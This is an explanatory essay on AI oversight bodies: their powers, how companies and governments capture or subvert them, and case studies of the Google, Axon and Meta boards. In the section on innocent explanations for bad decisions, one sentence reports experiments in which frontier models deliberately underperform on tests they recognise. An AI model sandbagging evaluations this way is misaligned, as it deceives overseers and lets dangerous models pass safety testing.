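# Capture of AI oversight bodies and the problem of how much power to give them

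## What is an AI oversight body, and what powers can it hold?

An AI oversight body is an organisation that checks the companies that develop or deploy artificial intelligence. Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. An oversight body may be part of the company that builds such a model, belong to a government, or answer to several governments. It may only be able to give advice, or it may also have the power to stop a model's release. Companies can ignore a body that has too little power, but if it has enough power to matter, companies, politicians or insiders may try to control it for their own ends.

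### Kinds of oversight body

The oversight body closest to an AI company is its own board of directors, or a trust with authority over that board. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that has the right to elect a majority of its directors (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026). A company can also pay for a board outside its own structure, as Meta did with the Oversight Board that reviews what Facebook and Instagram users may post. Private evaluators, such as the non-profit METR in California, test models and report what they find. American developers will soon need more of them, because a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

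Governments run testing institutes, which examine models but may have no authority over the companies that made them. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A regulator, by contrast, has legal authority. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) defines it as an entity that a statute authorises to impose obligations through means such as licensing, inspection and enforcement. The EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, fits that definition.

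An international authority would do for AI roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Such an authority is still a proposal for frontier models. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

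### Powers in rising order

The kind of body says little about its strength. A private trust may be able to replace a company's directors while a government institute cannot compel the same company to hand over a document. The powers themselves give a better guide, and they run roughly from weak to strong:

1. Advise. The company or government hears an opinion and stays free to reject it. The EU's AI Act Advisory Forum works this way. In November 2026 its members elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.
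2. See information. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks (a developer's written plan for handling dangerous capabilities) and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.
3. Publish. A body that may release its findings can cost a company customers, investors or public trust without giving it a single order. The power is worth much less if the company can veto the text.
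4. Set standards. The Basel Committee, which writes international rules for banks, has only this power, and national supervisors put its rules into force.
5. Demand changes. The model stays in use on new terms. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes terms of this sort for models that developers use internally: cutting a model off from networks, restricting its tools, slowing its deployment or requiring another audit.
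6. Block a model. Blocking power is the authority to stop or delay a model's training, release or use. Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under one of them, the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before any release of an advanced model, Hashim and colleagues report.
7. Fine. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
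8. Dismiss a company's leaders. Whoever elects most of a board can replace the people who appoint the chief executive. Bank supervisors have a still harsher version for extreme cases, in which they take a failing bank away from its owners.

The order is approximate, and a fine can be weaker than a block. Under the EU's limit, a company with a global turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of €600 million. It might choose to pay that if delaying a model would cost more, whereas a block would remove that choice. Fines also help enforce the powers lower in the order, because a company that faces no penalty for refusing a request for documents can treat the request as optional. Dismissal is the most far-reaching power, but it is poorly suited to correcting a fault in one model.

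### Formal power and usable power

A statute or trust deed can grant any of these powers, but whether a body can use them depends on its access to the models, its staff, its money and its legal protection.

Mehta proposes a measure of testing that puts a number on access. It counts the hours that experts spend attacking a model to find its faults, then multiplies each tester's hours by a weight for independence from the developer and another for access. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1.0, permission to retrain the model 0.7, a programming interface with raised usage limits 0.4, and the ordinary interface alone 0.2. A fully independent tester who works for 1,000 hours through the ordinary interface is thus credited with 200 hours. Mehta presents the weights as placeholders, so that figure is only illustrative. The discount itself is better justified, because external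 evaluators, including government institutes, often get less access than the developer's own testers, and an unweighted total of hours doesn't show the difference.

Having too few staff can limit an oversight body just as much. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They deal with several of the world's richest companies, each of which has far more engineers who know its models from the inside.

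The best evidence on funding and legal protection comes from older fields of regulation. The OECD surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries, most of them in energy, communications, transport and water, and concluded that the source of a regulator's funds matters less than how its budget is decided and spent. A yearly budget vote gives politicians more leverage than a multi-year settlement. Quintyn and Taylor (2004), in *Should Financial Sector Regulators Be Independent?*, add that fees from industry reduce political interference but make the regulator depend on the firms it supervises, and that the fees may run short in a crisis, when the work is heaviest. They also found countries where a bank could sue supervisors personally over their work, which makes supervisors hesitate to use even the powers they legally have. Long appeals have a similar effect, and Quintyn and Taylor recommend a legal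 time limit on them.

### Capture, subversion and what resembles them

A body is captured when it keeps operating but comes to serve a particular interest instead of the purpose it was set up for. In industry capture, it serves the companies it oversees. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a strict definition of industry capture, under which regulation must move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's because of "the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it must therefore say what the public interest required, in terms that others could dispute, and show that policy shifted away from it and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

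The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter, in an article for ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. A company trust has no statute, but its founding deed can serve the same purpose.

Carpenter and Moss accept that this high bar will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are more common. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney argued that the commission could be made useful to the railroads and would lean further towards their view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. It shows that one interested observer expected capture, which is a good reason to investigate but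 doesn't prove that capture happened.

Other writers define capture much more broadly. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whom *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites, defines it as any process through which special interests affect state intervention. This definition is useful for finding channels of influence, but it would also include a company's open reply to a public consultation, so the narrower definition is the better test of whether a given body has gone wrong.

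Capture can be intentional without involving bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that industry capture need not be corrupt, and *Law Proofing the Future* describes a respectable-looking form of it, in which large technology companies promote their own internal procedures as "best practices", knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to comply. The officials who adopt those procedures may sincerely believe they are raising standards.

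Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. It is strong when the public would do better to abolish the body or replace it completely. Evidence of some capture therefore does not by itself justify abolition.

Political capture occurs when office-holders use a body for their own ends, such as punishing or favouring a company. The British think tank Policy Exchange, in *Capture of independent sectoral regulators* (2013), named it as a current threat to regulators alongside conventional capture by industry. Mehta treats it as the inverse of industry capture and complains that AI governance proposals rarely address it. A government agency with real authority over AI developers could use safety reporting as a pretext to spy on their capabilities, press them to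 cooperate with intelligence services, order them to build in backdoors, or retaliate against a company that had fallen out of favour. Other groups, such as trade unions, campaigners and consumer lobbies, can also capture a body.

Subversion means disabling or bypassing a body, for example by removing its members, cutting its funds or withholding information from it. Indonesia's banking crisis of the late 1990s shows how it differs from political capture. Supervisors hesitated to act against banks with ties to President Suharto's family, which was capture because the supervisory system kept running but spared the president's circle. Then, according to some accounts that Quintyn and Taylor relay, the president's direct instructions overrode the central bank's procedures for lending to troubled banks, which amounts to subversion because it bypassed the institution. The two can also work together,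 since a credible threat to cut a body's budget may make it obey without any cut.

A bad decision by an oversight body is not in itself evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss list mistakes, coincidence and bureaucratic drift among the innocent reasons why an industry may gain from regulation. AI testing adds another, because experiments have shown that frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. An honest and well-run institute might therefore clear a dangerous model even if nobody had pressured it.

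Contact with companies or ministers is not a sign of capture either. The OECD regards it as inevitable and desirable, because ministers set policy and companies have to carry out the decisions, but it distinguishes due from undue influence. Influence is easier to defend when it is open and the body still makes its own decisions and gives reasons that outsiders can check. Openness is not enough by itself, because powerful lobbies can use a consultation to delay or block a decision, or urge ministers to pressure the regulator. When a legislature openly rewrites a body's mandate, it changes the body's purpose, and critics then have to argue about the new law.

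### The trade-off between power and capture

James Madison described the general problem in Federalist No. 51, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution. He wrote that those who design a government must first enable it to control the governed and then "oblige it to control itself". For AI, this means giving an oversight body enough authority over the companies it oversees, then making sure that something holds the body to its purpose.

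The authority that makes an oversight body effective also makes control of it more valuable, so capture becomes harder to prevent. This is the power-versus-capture trade-off. Nobody gains much by steering a panel that can only advise. If the same panel could delay a competitor's model for six months, control of it would be worth six months of the competitor's sales, however honestly the panel had behaved so far.

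Bank supervision offers some evidence of this tension. Quintyn and Taylor warn that regulators free from political control run a greater risk of capture by the industry. Researchers writing for the World Bank found that independence from politicians improved supervision across many types of bank, but that it could backfire where supervisors were too powerful. They suggest capture by private firms as a possible explanation, but they cannot confirm it because their indicator covers only independence from the public sector.

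Madison's main safeguard was the government's dependence on the people, with further precautions in case elections were not enough. A company trust or a private evaluator does not face voters at all, so its designers have to find other safeguards. Without them, a body can fail in any of these ways:

| Failure | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Weak and ignored | An advisory panel warns that a model helps users to make pathogens, and the company releases it the next morning. |
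| Strong and serving the overseen companies | A regulator makes the largest developer's in-house safety test a condition of every licence, and smaller rivals cannot afford to run it. |
| Strong and used by a third party | A minister has the licensing agency hold up a safe model because the company's founder funded the opposition. |

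## How are oversight bodies captured or subverted?

Most ways of influencing an oversight body are legal, and many look like ordinary participation in policy. A company might hire a former official or explain its technology to people who know less about it, and the officials may welcome both. Companies can use the same methods on legislators before a body exists, because legislators decide what powers it will have. Much of the evidence on AI concerns that earlier stage, since regulators have only recently begun to enforce AI rules.

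### Which channels AI companies use

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts about how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, mostly with academics, current and former congressional staff, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Each expert saw a table of possible channels of influence and chose the ones they thought mattered most at the time.

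| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials, speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers who in turn advise policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' regard for technical or social standing | 7 |
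| Media capture | Influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Fund campaigns, offer invitations and prestige | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stall committees, file repeated challenges | 1 |
| Information overload | Send more material than officials can assess | 1 |
| Private threats | Warn of lawsuits or other harm | 0 |

These counts record what informed outsiders believed, and the table they saw may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy, but many worried about the industry's influence, mainly that it would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is what people in AI debates usually mean by capture.

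In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as the revolving door), market influence, elusion of law, and influence over research and public debate. They then labelled 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from stories researchers had shared with one another and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

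The articles contained 249 instances of these mechanisms, and only 11 articles contained none. Attempts to shape public debate were the most common category, followed by elusion of law. Companies disregarded an existing law in 17% of the articles and relied on a contentious reading of one in 14%. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation (16%), followed by complaints about red tape (15%).

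Both studies rank the framing of debate at or near the top, but they differ sharply on lobbying. Interviewees named advocacy as important in 13 of the 17 interviews, whereas lobbying appeared in only 3% of the Reuters articles, compared with 40% of those the researchers collected themselves. Lobbying mostly takes place out of reporters' sight, so the low Reuters figure is weak evidence of how common it is. The gap between the two percentages also shows how much the result depends on the choice of articles.

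The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Some categories are very broad and include conduct such as breaking copyright law, which is wrong but is not in itself capture. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs, and their work is most useful as a catalogue of tactics.

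### Money and lobbying

*The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic explanation of how an industry can buy influence in a democracy. Stigler treated regulation as something that political parties supply and industries demand. He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves, and that the rules then work mainly to their advantage.

A government can give an industry cash subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer protection from competitors over subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices even though the refiners would have been just as happy with a subsidy of $2.5 billion.

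Voters tolerate such arrangements because fighting them isn't worth the effort. The oil quota cost each of roughly 200 million Americans about $25 a year, hardly enough to justify studying oil policy and organising against it. The refiners had enough at stake to justify a permanent campaign. Parties need votes and resources, and an industry can supply both through donations, fund-raising and publicity. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to work to elect a more obliging successor.

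The AI industry has the same advantages. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year were with companies. Trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and many companies that publicly supported regulation were much less supportive in private.

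Campaign money has since become more prominent. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Musk had many other business and political interests, so the whole sum should not be counted as AI money. A clearer case is a super PAC backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections, and this one's backers have pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly AI policies.

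Stigler's prediction that industries will seek barriers to entry fits AI less well, at least on the evidence from 2024. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought such barriers irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, presumably because the price already keeps most rivals out. Another thought large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would spare them new expense and force competitors to match them.

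### The revolving door

Officials who hope to work for a company later have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Officials who used to work for a company may bring its assumptions with them. A company that hires a former official gains someone who knows how the rules came about and whom to call.

Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs known as a critic of the technology industry. After leaving office, he became a shareholder in and adviser to the French developer Mistral, and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum, a meeting to inform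 senators about AI. Birhane and colleagues found ten revolving-door cases in the articles they reviewed, six of them American, three British and one French. In four of the ten, an official still held a stake in a company while in public office.

Experts disagree about how much this matters for AI. Some of those interviewed in 2024 did not consider it a major problem. Others expected it to grow once governments began to enforce AI rules, because the people who wrote the first rules would be valuable to companies. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were outside the industry.

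Some companies have also paid for government staff directly, by funding technical specialists in congressional offices. A former staffer told Wei and colleagues that such expertise makes an office less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. The outcome alone doesn't show whether this is capture or better-informed people writing better rules.

Research on other industries is mixed on whether the prospect of an industry job makes regulators more lenient. Some studies reviewed in von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* found that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, since toughness is a sign of competence. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later take industry jobs become more supportive of industry in their last year in office. Banning regulators from taking industry jobs would remove the temptation to favor future employers,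 but it would also make it harder for AI oversight bodies to recruit people who understand the technology, whom they already struggle to hire.

### Dependence on information and expertise

An oversight body usually has to learn about a model from the company that built it. The company can exploit this by sending more technical material than officials can digest, or only the material that suits it. Even an honest official may then reach the conclusion the company wanted, a problem known as information capture.

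Boeing lobbied for decades for the right to certify its own work. Von Knebel argues that the federal regulator's reliance on this self-certification contributed to the 737 MAX disasters, because the regulator missed critical safety problems.

AI developers have a similar advantage. Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies revealed little about their training data. Companies can also steer a discussion toward subjects they know better than anyone else. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Even if the figures are correct, the discussion is no longer about the political question of what the rules should achieve.

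Companies can also set the terms of debate by acting first. Several experts worried that voluntary measures, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and developers' 2023 commitments to the White House, would become the starting point for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can be beneficial. A regulator can sensibly adopt a company's framework if it works, but it needs enough expertise of its own to judge whether it does.

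Outside experts could supply that knowledge, but many of them depend on the industry too. Academic researchers often need a company's computers to study large models, and their funding may influence which questions they pursue. Companies can benefit without changing anyone's opinion, by promoting researchers who already agree with them through endowed professorships or seats on advisory boards.

Public consultations are an obvious place to check whether companies are overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 40 US federal consultations related to AI. They removed very short comments and mass campaigns, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 submissions.

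Businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses were also not unusually likely to cite their own work. Of the 38 organisations that made 55% of all self-citations, ten were businesses.

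Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture. This correction is useful but narrow, because they counted citations rather than measuring influence. Earlier research found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules. Companies may also leave legal citations to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. Companies that can explain their positions in private meetings have less need to cite sources in public comments.

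### Shared outlook and status

Officials can come to share an industry's view of the world even if the industry gives them nothing. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and developed the idea to explain financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. He identified three channels: people are more easily persuaded by those they see as part of their own group, those in their social networks, and those they consider higher in status.

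Status seems to be the strongest of these in AI policy. It came up in seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews, and one expert said that elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Some executives who oppose regulation portray outside critics as out of date and insist that only people who build the systems understand the risks. Personal networks also matter. One interviewee attributed an executive's influence partly to the number of relationships the executive had built.

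Group identity has worked differently in AI than Kwak described in finance. Lobbyists appealed to officials' existing loyalties, to a political party in the United States or to national companies in Europe. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry.

Cultural capture is difficult to prove or prevent because a captured official may sound the same as one persuaded by good arguments. Many interviewees thought targeted measures could do little about it, although recruiting officials from varied backgrounds and making them aware of the problem may help.

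### Threats

A company may also threaten an oversight body with lawsuits, bad publicity or the loss of investment. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but withdrew the remark within days. Birhane and colleagues describe a related tactic, in which companies withhold digital services from places whose rules they want to change.

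None of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that companies were using private threats to influence American AI policy. Congressional staff would probably have known of crude threats against legislators, so this is some evidence that companies weren't making them. It is weaker evidence about threats against agencies with power over a particular model, which barely existed in early 2024. Interviewees may also have been unaware of threats that succeeded in private, since these have few witnesses. Formal models of bribery and threats (explained in a later section) suggest that the two work best together.

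Governments can also make threats, using tools that companies lack. Birhane and colleagues cite the US refusal of visas to British social media campaigners in 2025 as an example of retaliation against critics of the industry. Members of an oversight body who depend on a government for their jobs or their right to travel have reason to notice such cases, even if nobody threatens them directly.

### Control over appointments

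Whoever chooses the members of an oversight body may not need to influence them afterwards. Only four of the 52 members of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines, were ethicists, and a participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". According to von Knebel, the group removed proposed "red lines" against autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens in favour of what industry representatives called a positive vision.

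A body's composition can suggest capture but doesn't prove it. The group could have dropped its red lines after a fair argument, and a panel without industry members would have known less about the systems it was discussing. But when members share a viewpoint from the start, nobody has to lobby them, so a record of meetings and donations would show no sign of capture.

Politicians can use appointments in the same way, to pick people who will be lenient with a favoured company or harsh with an opponent. Stigler thought lecturing commissioners about their duty was pointless in such cases. He argued that the only way to get a different commission is to change its political support and reward its members for something other than serving the industry.

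### Subversion

The simplest way to subvert an oversight body is to remove so many members that the rest can't lawfully decide anything. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US agency that checks whether counter-terrorism programmes respect privacy, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the three members whom Democrats had selected, leaving one member in office. The board still existed in law, but it could no longer open new investigations or issue formal reports.

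A quorum rule is meant to stop a small faction from acting in the name of the whole oversight body, but it also lets anyone who can dismiss enough members stop the body from acting. Doing so requires no new legislation and no decision about any particular programme. An AI licensing board with the same rule would have the same weakness. If the law allowed a model's release unless the board objected, leaving the board without a quorum would have the same effect as approving the release.

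Budget cuts can also lead to capture, though more slowly. Von Knebel finds that understaffed regulators rely more heavily on the companies they oversee for information and even for staff. Wei and colleagues suggest that fully funding the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, could reduce the government's reliance on industry expertise. A cut would increase that reliance. The institute would still publish evaluations, but more of its information would come from the developers.

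A government can also change a body's task without cutting its staff or budget. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, shifted its focus towards national security and crime, and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers could do this without a vote in Parliament because no statute defined the institute's mandate. The episode shows how easily a minister could narrow a similar institute's work to protect a company. It is not clear evidence of subversion, because the change was public and a government may reasonably set new priorities.

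Sometimes an oversight body keeps its mandate but stops enforcing the rules. Birhane and colleagues cite reports by the campaign group Public Citizen that the Trump administration halted or dropped hundreds of enforcement cases against companies. They also criticise the European Commission for accepting the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before the law had taken full effect.

Companies have less power to dismiss or defund a body, but they can withhold what it needs to see. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described the risk that developers would stonewall officials or answer them slowly. A developer that releases only favourable test results may lead the body to a wrong conclusion, which is a route to capture, while one that refuses all access prevents it from reaching any conclusion. A slow reply can be almost as effective as a refusal, since a report on a model's dangers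 is of limited use a year after the model's release.

### How to show capture

Describing these channels is much easier than proving that one of them changed a decision. Under Carpenter and Moss's strict standard, an accuser must show that policy moved away from the public interest because of the industry's efforts. In his 2014 chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter observes that generations of researchers have found correlations between agency decisions and private interests but have had great difficulty demonstrating capture or its extent.

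Stigler's own evidence for capture may also have an innocent explanation. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which competed with railways mainly over short distances. Stigler found that states with shorter average rail hauls had stricter limits, as one would expect if railways had shaped the rules. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay another possibility. States with long rail hauls may have been thinly populated, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on emptier roads, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

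Later researchers looked for settings that ruled out such explanations. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared federal and state supervisors who took turns examining the same American banks on a fixed schedule. Because the bank stayed the same and neither side chose the timing, a consistent difference in ratings had to come from the supervisors. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Where state supervisors were more lenient, banks failed more often and repaid less of their government aid.

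That is strong evidence of costly leniency, but it doesn't establish industry capture. The differences were related to how much weight supervisors gave the local economy and, to some extent, to the supervisors' resources. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the revolving door as an explanation. A state supervisor who spares a bank to protect local jobs may be making a serious mistake without serving the bank's owners.

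Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) came closer to identifying a motive in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a study of US patent examiners, many of whom later work for firms that apply for patents. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that eventually hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. The researchers also found that this leniency led the office to issue lower-quality patents, as measured by later citations, which makes it less likely that future employers simply filed better applications. They call their results suggestive of capture rather than conclusive.

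The Cédric O case would need the same kind of work. An investigator could take the public interest from the AI Act itself, which aims at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. But the Act also aims to promote the use of AI, and a defender of the exemption could point to that. The investigator would then have to compare drafts of the law to see whether the exemption, or something close to it, survived. They would also need evidence that Mistral's lobbying made a difference, since the French government might have wanted to protect a national company anyway. The public evidence shows a conflict of interest and an attempt to influence the law, but not whether the attempt succeeded.

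AI testing institutes could produce better evidence than this. If two of them took turns evaluating the same developer's models with the same access, persistent differences in their verdicts would at least show where to look for capture. Records of meetings, job offers and changes to draft reports could then help to determine whether the differences came from capture or from differences in method or competence.

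### Capture as an argument against regulation

Some critics conclude that governments should create fewer regulators if companies tend to take them over. *Law Proofing the Future* makes a careful version of this argument. It predicts that companies such as Google and Facebook will shape any rules written specifically for new technology, because each has a lot at stake while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else. It recommends leaving most problems to the general law of injury, contract and crime, which courts have developed over a long time and which applies to everyone.

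The argument is strong where the likely result is a licensing scheme written by the largest developers, but the theory behind it does not show that every rule will turn out that way. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that within a few years of Stigler's article, the United States broadly deregulated airlines, trucking and other industries and adopted environmental and consumer rules that business opposed. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that regulation is sometimes worse than the problem it is meant to fix but denies that it always is. Carpenter, in *Challenges in Measuring Regulatory Capture*, similarly describes capture as neither inevitable nor fatal to agencies.

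An industry may lobby for an absence of rules. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared this outcome more than excessive regulation, and a government that declined to regulate for fear of capture would produce it without the industry having to lobby for it. Relying on courts would not remove the influence of money either, since large companies can afford longer lawsuits than the people they may have harmed.

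Accusations of capture can also serve the accuser's interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some warnings from technology companies and investors, and cite research on Boston, where claims that taxi regulators had been captured helped to legitimise the deregulation of ride-hailing. A self-interested warning may still be true, so it deserves the same test as any other allegation. The critic should name the body, explain how a company would steer it, and show that the public would be better off with no such body than with one that had stronger safeguards.

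## What happens when an oversight body has too little power?

Few people would bother to capture a body that only gives advice, but such a body can fail because the company can ignore it without consequence. The body sees only what the company shows it, and capable members leave once they realise how little they can change. Customers and lawmakers may still believe that somebody is checking the company. Technology companies have tried several such bodies, and governments now test frontier models on terms that developers can refuse.

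### Advisory boards at Google and Axon

Google's AI ethics council lasted nine days. The company announced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Its eight members, who included economists, philosophers and technologists, were to meet four times a year and write reports giving feedback on Google's AI projects, according to MIT Technology Review.

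The council collapsed over its membership. Fortune (2019) reported that Google employees published an open letter demanding the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* records that another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On 4 April Google added a note to its original announcement saying it was ending the council.

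The council had hardly had time to give any advice that Google could ignore, but Google could abolish it by editing a blog post. A council with a charter and fixed terms might have survived the dispute, or at least settled the question of its own membership.

In May 2022, the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, voted 8–4 against a pilot of Project ION, a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. One week after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the weapon anyway, for schools and other potential sites of mass shootings. The board had never evaluated that use, as its former members explain in the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*.

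The board's chair, Barry Friedman, later told The Markup (2023) that he had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without consulting the board. The board's operating principles required that consultation. Nine of the 12 members resigned within a week. They wrote that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. The promise to consult them was their only formal protection, and Axon faced no penalty for breaking it.

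The resignations led Axon to halt the project, which the vote had not done. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports that Smith called it unfortunate that members had left before the company could address their technical questions. But members can resign only once, and afterwards the company no longer has to face them. Axon went on to buy a maker of military drones.

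### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta gave its Oversight Board more power than either of these bodies had. The company, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and criticism of its role in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Around 20 experts from around the world now review Meta's decisions about what users may post. Meta must follow their rulings on individual posts, and it must respond publicly within 60 days to each of their non-binding recommendations about its rules and systems.

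Meta has obeyed every binding ruling, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years. The most difficult ruling came in 2023, when the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. In *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino 2026), Kenji Yoshino, a law professor and Board member, recalls that members feared Hun Sen would expel Facebook or shut down the country's internet. Meta disagreed with the ruling but took the video down. A company will sometimes keep a promise that goes against its interests if it made the promise publicly and in advance.

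The Board's binding power applies to very few posts, however. It received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025). Kate Klonick, a legal scholar who observed the Board's creation from inside the company, thinks it is misguided to criticize the Board for deciding so few cases, because many disputed removals are plain errors that Meta is happy to reverse. Yoshino, who asked repeatedly before joining whether the Board's decisions would be binding, thinks it has achieved more through its recommendations than through its rulings.

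The Oversight Board usually measures its influence on Meta by the share of its recommendations that Meta has adopted, which is about three-quarters, but the definition of adoption varies. The five-year review reports that Meta has "implemented" 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The 2024 report gives 74% of 317, including work still in progress and work that Meta says it already does. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) includes partial adoption in its figure of roughly 75%.

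Meta's own records show how much these definitions matter. According to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. An appendix from Meta sorts 89 of them by status: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term and two with no further updates. The 89 are probably the ones that were still open when the half-year began, so the small number completed doesn't refute the Board's figure. But counting work in progress as success can produce a high percentage long before users notice a difference.

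One recommendation shows how long that can take. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to build a framework for evaluating its work on elections and to report publicly on the results. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had created the framework. In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still published no metrics on how well its election enforcement worked. By then Meta had wrongly acted against an Instagram account of the American "No Kings" protest movement and the advertising accounts of Brazil's president.

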